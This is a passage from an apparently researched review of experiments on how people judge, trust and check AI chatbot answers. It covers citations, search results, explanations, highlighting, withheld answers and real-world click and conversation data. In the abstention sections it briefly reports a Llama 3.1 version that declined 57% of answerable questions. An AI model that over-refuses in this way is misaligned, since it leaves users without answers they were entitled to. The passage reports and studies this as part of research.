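In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot built on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, taken from the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others saw random links taken from other people's questions.

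Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The same analysis implies a rise of only 0.13 points for random ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference of 0.13 is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates (standard errors of about 0.09). Their analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are. However, *Just Checking* (2025) describes another study in which citations raised trust even when they were wrong or made up.

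Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), where a check meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the answers they didn't check. They may have checked because they were already doubtful, or the address may have made them doubtful. When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from their trust in answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address did not noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

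These checks are too rare to explain why random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. The gap is about 0.27 points, and people checked about a tenth of the answers, so each check would have to lower trust by about 2.7 points. But trust in the checked answers with random citations was only about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. Part of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the two groups of participants.

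The researchers also did not score the answers for accuracy. GPT-4 probably answered most of these questions correctly, and extra trust in a correct answer does no harm. The experiment shows that citations can raise trust even when people don't read them, but it does not show that the citations misled these participants.

Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a small pilot for a 2025 workshop, tested whether a hedge encourages people to open a citation. Participants saw AI answers to unfamiliar trivia questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened either a supporting source or an unrelated one. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and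 16% of those with an unrelated one.

The pilot had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Together with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that when participants did not open the source, they accepted almost every answer if the source was unrelated but only about 62% if it supported the answer, for no obvious reason. Combining hedges with citations still deserves a larger test, because readers could use the hedge to see which claim to check and the citation to check it more quickly.

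### Checking with evidence at hand

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar offered people a more prominent way to check. This was the experiment described earlier, in which a conversational style made people less sceptical of false information. Each of the 477 participants sent a chatbot one health question and received a false reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

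Some participants had no way to check the reply. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a verification button they had to press before continuing, or a verification button they could ignore. According to McVerry, nearly half of the people whose button was optional verified the information. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, so the warning icon alone did not reduce it.

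Every reply was false, so the experiment cannot show whether the button would also help people keep their trust in true information. People who chose to press it may also have been more sceptical from the start. Participants probably checked so often partly because they had only one reply to check and it concerned their health. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues had ten answers to check and only small numbers to point at.

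Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, studied answers that mixed true and false claims. They tested 560 participants, using newer models and the same three kinds of answer as the 2024 experiment described earlier. For example, one genuine answer was that swallowed gum usually passes through the digestive system. The version with a minor error kept this but added that gum often blocks the intestines and requires medical attention. In the version with a major error, the gum wrapped itself around the internal organs and caused uncontrollable laughter.

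One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw, beside each answer, screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. A third had to run a search, starting from a query the researchers had already typed in.

| Mean accuracy rating (out of 5) | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
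| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between genuine and minor error | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap in ratings between genuine answers and those with a minor error. Ratings of genuine answers stayed the same or rose, so the search results did not simply make people more suspicious. This is some of the best evidence that sources help people judge partly correct answers. However, participants again rated whole answers, so the ratings do not show whether they recognised the false claim about blockages.

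The quality of the results probably mattered a great deal. About 91% of them contained a correct answer, whereas online sources conflicted on the questions that Yazan and colleagues chose. Two-thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment contained an error, so participants had more reason to read the results carefully than most chatbot users do.

People who ran their own search were more confident in their ratings than people who saw fixed results, and they gave genuine answers higher scores, although the two sets of results were equally accurate. The researchers suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI supplies the evidence for its own answer. Both groups with search results rated the AI system lower overall than the group without them (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55). A company that relied on user satisfaction might therefore remove the search results, even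 though they helped people find errors.

The form of the evidence also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 short answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as a study's location and main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI explanation of why the answer was correct or incorrect. The shares of right and wrong answers in the table were calculated from the published averages and the 30% error rate.

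| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how they treated errors. People with AI explanations accepted almost every right answer and about 60% of the wrong ones. People with the three paragraphs caught more errors than people with the full article, but they also rejected more right answers. In both the paragraph and article groups, the share of right answers accepted was about 65 percentage points higher than the share of wrong ones accepted. With explanations, the gap was only 39 points. The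 paragraphs therefore let people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the full article did, in less time.

The researchers instructed a model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. This design put the explanations at a disadvantage, although the model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. An AI that tried to find errors would probably have been more useful, but a non-expert cannot easily tell an independent check from a defence of the original answer.

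The kind of evidence made little difference to accuracy for simple answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the full article. They were significantly less accurate with explanations, but the drop with paragraphs was not significant. A summary may combine claims from several parts of an article, and three paragraphs may not cover them all. Long AI answers have the same problem unless each claim has its own passage.

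The researchers excluded data from people who rarely opened the evidence, so their results show how well people judge answers when they look at evidence, but not how often they would choose to look.

### Explanations that make errors convincing

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when nobody asks. These reasons may help a reader notice a mistake, or they may make the mistake more believable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from an AI. Half of the replies were wrong. Participants could open links in the reply but were asked not to search the web.

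| Agreement with the AI | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

When shown only an answer, people agreed with the AI more often if it was wrong than if it was right. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, though people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers that came with links but no explanation.

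Participants opened at least one link in about 26% of the tasks that offered them, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. In an earlier study by the same team, the rate was about 64%, but its 16 participants were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher. Being watched may make people more careful, so experiments may not accurately show how often people open sources in daily use.

When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. Most people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. The links led to whole web pages, so readers had to find the passage that answered the question. Kim and colleagues note that AI search tools often cite sources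 that do not support their statements, so citations in everyday use can be worse than those in the experiment.

The links also made participants less likely to accept a wrong answer but more confident in whatever answer they chose. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

An explanation can also help expose an error if it contradicts the answer. One reply stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A non-expert can work out from these figures that the share is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.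 But with only three cases, something else about the questions might explain the difference. Even if contradictions help, most people missed or ignored them here.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with source passages. Their 80 participants each judged 20 difficult claims, half of them true. Some claims had more than one part, such as the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. For each claim, one group had no help, one read ten passages from Wikipedia, and another read an explanation by GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims.

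| | No help | Wikipedia passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Time per claim | – | 2.5 minutes | 1.0 minute |

The second and third rows divide the claims by whether GPT-3.5 explained them correctly, even for people who never saw its explanations. People were as accurate overall with explanations as with the passages and took less than half the time, but they did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Many participants said they found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, though the quotes or the reasoning were sometimes wrong.

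Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One group saw arguments for and against each claim, and a final group saw both the explanation and the passages. Both remedies reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone did. The argument against a true claim could be very poor. One was that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim that it had more than 13. That mistake is easy to see, but a non-expert would have more trouble spotting a false fact about the planet.

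Each group had only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

Links between an answer and its evidence can also mislead people when all the evidence is already on the page. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the evidence was the question itself. The name stands for "highlighted chain of thought", a method in which a model marks important facts in a question and then marks where its answer uses them. In a word problem about apples, for example, the number of apples could have the same colour in the question and in the calculation.

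Sixty-three students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Half of the answers were wrong, and students had up to two minutes for each. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
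| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights saved time and helped students recognise right answers, but the share of wrong answers that students accepted rose from 28% to 45%. A highlight can correctly show where a number came from even if the calculation that uses it is wrong. Students may have taken the highlights as a sign that the whole answer was right. The experiment was small and individual scores varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

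Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve average accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. With their figures, this happens when

share of answers that are right > 17.4 ÷ (17.4 + 5.7), or about 75%

where 17.4 is the loss in percentage points on wrong answers and 5.7 is the gain on right ones. The same calculation for Si and colleagues suggests that explanations beat passages when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models often exceed both thresholds.

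But average accuracy is a poor measure of whether an aid helps people find errors. At the rates in the experiment, if the AI were right 95% of the time, students would score about 83% with highlights and about 79% without them, while someone who accepted every answer would score 95%. As models improve, aids that encourage acceptance will tend to score better on this measure, even if they make the remaining errors harder to notice. Such aids may suit a reader who wants quick answers and can tolerate an occasional mistake, but they don't suit someone checking a medicine dose.

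### When a citation helps a non-expert

A citation is most likely to help when it leads to evidence about the exact claim, when the relevant passage is short and already on the screen, and when the reader can understand it. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and no experiment described here tested all three together.

An article about the First Punic War is relevant to every claim in the earlier reply, but a sentence stating that the war ended in 241 BCE is enough to check the date. A citation at the end of the reply does not show which claims the source covers, so readers may assume that it supports all of them. None of these experiments compared a citation at the end of a partly correct answer with separate citations for each claim. The cited passage must also be accurate, because a page that repeats the AI's mistake, like the one Yazan and colleagues described about plant diversity,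 will only reassure the reader.

The evidence for showing people short passages is stronger. Irons and colleagues found that three paragraphs worked about as well as a full article and took less time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people shown ten passages averaging 188 words took about two and a half minutes to judge each claim. Kim and colleagues offered only links, which most people never opened.

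The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile shows how much this could matter. The student making revision notes had no reason to check a claim with a one in eight chance of being false, because a check took 3 minutes and paid only if that chance was above 16.7%. Suppose that a passage beside each claim cut the time to 33 seconds, and that the student then caught 80% of false claims, roughly as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. A check would pay if the chance of error was above

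0.55 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or about 3.4%

where 0.55 is the cost of a check and 20 is the cost of correcting a mistake later, both in minutes. Checking all eight claims would take about 4 minutes and save about 16 on average. The student would probably also reject one of the seven true claims by mistake, which would reduce the benefit. If the passages discussed the war but not the specific claims, the chance of catching an error would be close to zero, and even these short checks would waste time.

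None of these experiments varied how difficult the evidence was, so the condition that readers can understand the passage is mostly an inference. Irons and colleagues deliberately used articles written for the general public. A patient who reads a clinical trial report might find the same percentage as in the AI's answer without realising that it refers to a different dose or group of patients. An AI could explain the passage in simpler words, but the patient would then have to decide whether to trust that explanation.

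## Experiments in which the AI withholds part or all of an answer

Marks, hedges and citations leave doubtful claims in the answer, so they help only readers who notice them and respond well. A chatbot can instead withhold an answer, or some of its claims, when its confidence in them is too low, which is called *selective abstention*. This protects even readers who would never open a source. But it can remove true claims along with false ones, and readers have to work out what an omission means.

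In experiments, people trusted an AI more when it hid claims that the researchers knew to be false. But clinicians missed more treatments when an AI withheld some of its predictions than when they worked without AI. People were also less satisfied with refusals than with false answers.

### Three forms of abstention

If the chatbot has low confidence in its end date for the First Punic War, it could decline to answer the whole question, leave out the date without telling the user, or leave it out and tell the user it has done so.

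| | What the reader sees | True claims kept | What the reader can conclude about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining the question | "I am unable to answer that." | 0 of 7 | There is nothing left to judge |
| Leaving the date out silently | "The war began in 264 BCE." | 7 of 7 | Nothing new, because the reply looks complete |
| Leaving the date out with a notice | "The war lasted from 264 BCE to [date withheld]." | 7 of 7 | The other claims passed some kind of check |

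Declining to answer is wasteful when most of the answer is true. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, about 34% of eight-claim answers contain at least one error. A system that withheld exactly those answers would remove every false claim, but also nearly six true claims for each false one. It would remove fewer true claims if errors cluster in the same answers. A refusal does leave readers aware that they lack an answer. This has some value because, as Marcoccia and colleagues found, people rarely say "I don't know" once an AI has given them an answer.

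When a chatbot silently omits a wrong date, the reader still gets the true claims and never sees the error. But the reader can't tell whether the chatbot left the date out because of low confidence or because the date was unimportant. If the chatbot also fails to remove another false claim, the reader has no reason to be more careful than usual with that claim.

A notice shows that the system checks its claims, but not how strictly. If the system removes every claim it gives less than a 90% chance of being true, and its confidence is well calibrated, each remaining claim has at least a 90% chance of being true, but a reader can't conclude this without knowing the cutoff. A notice that names the missing item is also more useful than an unmarked gap, because the reader knows to look up when the war ended.

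### Hiding false claims or highlighting them

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared hiding with marking. Their 148 participants, all IBM employees, imagined that they were journalists and read four AI-written biographies of people they had barely heard of. The biographies averaged 154 words and 34 facts, of which 43% were false. Each participant saw one of five designs:

- plain text
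- false parts highlighted in orange
- true parts highlighted in blue
- false parts replaced by "[..]"
- false parts reworded to be vague enough to be true

For example, if someone moved to Paris in 1950 but an answer gave the wrong city and year, the vague version might mention only a move abroad in the 1950s.

After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. The researchers picked the statement at random from the true and false facts in the original text. Participants could also open the person's Wikipedia page. The experiment therefore measured accuracy as well as trust, though each participant made only four judgements.

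| | Plain | False parts orange | True parts blue | False parts removed | False parts vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Rated correctness of the answer (out of 5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Rated completeness of the answer (out of 5) | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| Statements judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
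| Opened the Wikipedia page | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Both ways of hiding false content led to significantly higher trust and correctness ratings than the other three designs. Participants also judged statements more accurately with either method than with orange highlights, but not significantly more accurately than with plain text.

The result for orange highlights is surprising, because someone who rejected every orange statement and accepted the rest would have been right every time. Perhaps some participants did not understand the colour or did not believe it. The group shown orange highlights also opened Wikipedia less often than the other groups, though the differences were not significant. Earlier experiments by Do and colleagues found that coloured text raised trust, but in those experiments each person saw the plain version first and could compare the two.

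With the false parts hidden, participants could score well by accepting any statement that appeared in the biography and rejecting any that did not. The accuracy scores therefore do not show that hiding made people better at judging what they read. In ordinary use, readers would not be asked about the hidden false statements, and the benefit would be that they never saw them.

The hiding was also close to perfect, because human annotators had labelled every fact as true or false and the researchers corrected the vague sentences by hand. No known errors remained, so the extra trust was deserved. A real system would miss some errors. If it caught 55% of the false claims and wrongly removed 12% of the true ones, as SpanUQ did in the earlier comparison of confidence scores, about 28% of the remaining facts in these biographies would be false. The experiment cannot show whether readers would stay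 suitably cautious about what such a system left in.

The experiment also didn't test silent removal. In interviews beforehand, most of the six people asked preferred marking removed text with "[..]" to leaving the removal unmarked or adding a longer notice that mentioned uncertainty. The vague version comes closest to silent removal, because nothing marked the changed sentences. Participants rated the text with gaps as the least complete, but the difference was not statistically significant. Do and Geyer suggest that readers who knew more about the people described in the answers might have noticed missing information and rated the answers lower. Non-experts are less likely to notice that something important is missing.

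### Withholding some predictions and showing others

Omitting part of a biography rarely affects how a reader understands the rest. In a medical diagnosis, however, the parts of the answer are alternatives or combinations, so omitting one may affect how people judge that part.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that withheld some parts of its output and showed others, as a chatbot would if it left out only the doubtful claims. The participants were 259 clinicians in nine US states. Clinicians are experts, so their reactions may differ from those of lay readers.

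The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The AI scored how likely each condition was from 0 to 100, and clinicians chose which treatments to give.

Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI, three of which included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as inaccurate. The AI showed every prediction to 125 clinicians, but for the other 134 it replaced the inaccurate ones with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold, and included some correct ones (about 11% of the 28) to make the system more realistic.

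The table covers decisions about the conditions with these 28 predictions. A dagger (†) marks a significant difference from working alone.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%† | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%† | 42%† |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%† | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought the rate of unneeded treatments back to about the level of clinicians working alone, but the rate of missed treatments stayed about 11 percentage points above that level. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that withholding partly restored accuracy. The evidence is limited because they compared each AI condition with working alone, not with the other AI condition. The gain in accuracy from 50% to 55% could be partly due to chance.

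Clinicians missed more treatments when told "the model defers to you" than when they worked alone, but about as many as when they saw the model's wrong predictions. For patients who had the condition, those wrong predictions were usually low scores, which falsely indicated that the condition was unlikely.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Clinicians had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue, but this may not have prevented the misreading. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to other causes. Neither explanation fits all the results, because both imply that clinicians should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than when working alone, and they did not.

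Some of the rise in missed treatments could also have come from fatigue or another change during the survey, because everyone worked alone first and the rise was similar in both AI groups. Having some clinicians work without AI throughout would have helped to rule this out.

Among the 181 clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% when they worked alone to 43% when the AI withheld its prediction. Among the 78 who had used AI, it rose only from 35% to 37%. Experience may help people understand what a withheld prediction means, but the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was significant. The experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians.

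Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found a clearer benefit in a task based on conservation data. Their AI made a single prediction, which it either showed or withheld entirely. People's judgements improved significantly when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. No other predictions were on the screen to influence how people interpreted the missing one.

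### How silence affects the use of later advice

An AI that sometimes withholds advice may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

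One group received AI advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the series. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those two.

| Switched to the AI's recommendation | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
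| 115 people who rated their own expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The change differed significantly between the two rows, but the drop in the second row was not significant by itself. The AI withheld advice at random, and all of its advice was sound, so better advice cannot explain the results. They show how people reacted to an AI that was sometimes silent and had told them to expect this. The instructions said the AI deliberately gave advice only when it would help.

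Another small difference was that, in place of the two silences, the comparison group received recommendations for the other good option, even when they had already chosen well. This could have annoyed confident people, but the researchers found no sign that those who encountered more disagreement accepted less advice later.

The AI's occasional silence seems to have kept confident people receptive to its advice rather than made them more receptive. Among confident people whose first choice was wrong, acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always gave it. When the AI sometimes stayed silent, acceptance went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires people who must keep weighing it against their own opinion. Confident people did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64),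 but the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference.

People's opinion of their own expertise predicted how they reacted when the AI withheld advice, but how well they chose before seeing advice did not. So some of the confident group were probably non-experts who overrated their knowledge.

All the advice was good, so the results cannot show whether silence would help either group reject bad advice. Accepting more advice could only help or do nothing. A small drop in acceptance among less confident people, which would be a loss with an AI that is always right, could be a gain if the AI were often wrong.

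### Reactions to "I am unable to answer"

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared refusals with true and false answers. They showed 599 Americans 18 general questions with responses from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of the other responses were true and half were deliberately false. Some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

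| Refusals out of 18 | Reason given | Satisfaction with true answers (out of 5) | With false answers | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 | No | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 | Yes | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 | No | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 | Yes | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People were much less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Giving a reason for refusing helped significantly when refusals were rare, but not when there were four refusals.

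Participants did not know which answers were false, and on average they rated the false ones near the middle of the accuracy scale, so the finding does not mean that people would choose an answer they knew to be false. An answer that might be right can reasonably seem more useful than no answer. When asked whether they would rather get some answer than none, participants were close to neutral, averaging 3.03 out of 5. Refusals had no significant effect on ratings of the AI system as a whole.

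Refusals did not change how people judged the remaining answers. When the AI never refused, people rated the accuracy of true answers 3.98 out of 5 on average and false ones 3.06. In the four groups with refusals, the averages were 3.86 to 3.92 for true answers and 3.05 to 3.16 for false ones, and none of the differences between groups was significant. People therefore did not conclude that an AI that sometimes declines to answer is more reliable when it does.

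Participants were right not to trust the remaining answers more, because the researchers had spread the refusals evenly across the questions, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A system that withheld only its weakest answers would give people a reason to trust the others more, but this experiment cannot show whether they would notice. The results of Wolczynski and colleagues give little reason to expect that they would. In that study, the AI's silence did not raise confident people's faith in its advice relative to that of other participants, even though the instructions had given them a reason to think the AI was selective.

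Nahar and colleagues measured how much people want definite answers, using statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People with high scores preferred the system that never refused, and they were worse at telling true answers from false ones. A company that removed refusals to please these users would expose them to more false answers, which they are less able to recognise.

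### Hiding doubtful claims or showing them with a mark

The better a system can identify its errors, the less useful content it withholds along with them. If the hypothetical system described earlier hid the 125 of 1,000 claims instead of highlighting them, the reader would lose 30 false claims and 95 true ones.

For a reader who would believe every claim shown, hiding a claim is worthwhile when

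q × L > (1 − q) × V

where q is the chance that the claim is false, L is the loss from believing it if it is false, and V is the benefit of believing it if it is true. Here, 24% of the hidden claims are false, so hiding them pays only if a false claim does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a true one does good. This is likely for the dose of a medicine but less so for background reading. If only 1% of all claims were false, the ratio would rise to 16.5, so hiding becomes harder to justify as models improve.

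Models can also abstain too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but declined to answer 57% of the answerable questions. How often a model abstains depends partly on how developers score refusals and wrong answers in training.

Marking doubtful claims should be at least as good as hiding them if readers use the marks well. A reader who ignores every marked claim ends up with the same information as if the system had hidden them, and one who checks the marked claims can recover the 95 true ones. However, participants in Do and Geyer's experiment did worse with orange highlights than with the false parts removed.

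Hiding part of an answer also avoids the anchoring that Yazan and colleagues described, because someone who sees only that the end date is missing can search for it without 243 BCE in mind.

These results support hiding claims when the system is nearly always right about which ones are false. Do and Geyer removed only claims that annotators had labelled false, so readers lost no true claims and would have gained nothing by recovering the hidden text. With a realistic system, most of the hidden claims could be true, and marking claims would then have a larger advantage over hiding them.

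For some claims, vague wording is a compromise between giving a precise answer and withholding it. If the chatbot wrote that the war ended "in the 240s BCE", the reply would be true and still useful to most readers, though not to a student who needs the exact year. The system would need a rough estimate of how far off its answer might be, and many claims have no useful vague version. Do and Geyer advise against vagueness where precision matters, as in medical decisions.

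They also propose hiding doubtful text but letting readers reveal it by moving the mouse over the gap, which none of these experiments tested. People open sources so rarely that many would probably leave the text hidden, which would protect those least likely to check it. Readers who revealed it would know that the system doubted it but would still need a way to check whether it was true.

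## What people do with AI answers in daily use

In most experiments so far, people knew they were in a study and judged answers to questions that researchers had chosen. In daily life, people ask their own questions, and nobody tells them to judge the reply. Browsing records show which pages people open afterwards, but rarely whether the AI answer was right. Saved conversations include the answer, so researchers can check it for errors, but they contain only the doubts that users typed. Audits measure how often answers are wrong without observing readers, and surveys record what people believe they do.

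People seem to open cited sources much less often than they say they do. The errors they complain about tend to be ones they already knew enough to catch, or that anyone could see.

### Clicks on cited sources

The clearest browsing figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). It covers Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, recorded by an app they had agreed to install. Google showed an AI summary for 18% of the 68,879 searches, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

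| Share of visits | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same click rates and finds that the differences between the two kinds of page remained significant after adjusting for features of the search query.

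The 1% may be slightly too low. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which sources the summaries cited. Some summaries had probably changed by then, and the researchers collected at most three sources from each.

It is often sensible to leave the sources unopened. Suppose someone looks up the running time of a film, 5% of AI summaries of this kind are wrong, and a mistake would waste 5 minutes. If checking the source catches 90% of errors, it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 5 minutes, or about 14 seconds, which is usually less than the time it takes to open and read a page.

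Still, people click on cited sources too rarely to catch most errors that way. If 5% of the summaries were wrong and every click on a cited source came from one of those, people would have opened a source for only one in five of the wrong summaries. They may have checked others with an ordinary search result or a second search, but browsing records don't show whether someone was checking a claim or just wanted to read more.

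### Errors that users challenge

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date, but the conversations show how people respond when they notice a mistake.

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied 24 WildChat conversations in which users challenged an error and kept challenging it after the chatbot replied. Erdal first narrowed the collection to 97,729 English conversations of at least six turns, then searched for user messages with words such as "wrong" or "actually", and for chatbots that apologised twice in a row.

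One user asked a chatbot for a paragraph about a Canadian court case on a patient's right to refuse treatment. The chatbot got the facts wrong three times, and once told the user "You are correct" but contradicted the user's correction in the same sentence. The user then pasted in a long passage from a reliable source. The chatbot's next paragraph, on the ethics of the case, was mostly right but still claimed that the patient's parents had opposed her decision. The user told it to leave the family out. Someone without the source would have had no reason to doubt that claim.

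Erdal analyses six of the conversations in detail. Three involved faulty web links, which a user can discover by clicking. In the other three, the user seems to have had the right answer already, such as the catalogue number of an asteroid. A non-expert who reads, incorrectly, that the First Punic War ended in 243 BCE has no link to test and no right answer to compare it with.

These 24 conversations out of 97,729 cannot be used to estimate how often people notice or miss errors, because Erdal found them by searching for objections. The search missed users who believed a false claim, users who doubted it and looked it up in another window, and users who gave up and closed the chat. It also left out people who objected only once.

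In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, check 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures, whether or not the user had complained. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Complaints were most characteristic of software development, where many users are experts and a program that doesn't run exposes the mistake.

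The share of failures that drew no complaint, 79%, is a poor estimate of how often people miss false claims. The failures included replies that misunderstood what the user wanted, and in most of the conversations the user sent only one message, so no complaint could appear. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no complaint.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original messages. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and the researchers classed most of the remaining failures as invisible too. But no users saw the new replies, so the test cannot show how people react to newer models' mistakes.

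*WaLLM* (2025), a smaller study, followed 96 users of a WhatsApp chatbot and recorded how they reacted to answers that researchers had judged unacceptable. It counted any correction, rephrased question or request for a new answer as a sign of doubt. Users showed none of these signs after nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers.

Some users who said nothing about an error in such studies had certainly missed it. In an experiment in *WikiChat* (2023), 40 people chatted with either GPT-4 or a chatbot that drew on Wikipedia, then commented on the conversation. Users praised some GPT-4 conversations without noticing the many plausible but false statements in them.

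### Whether the sources support the answers

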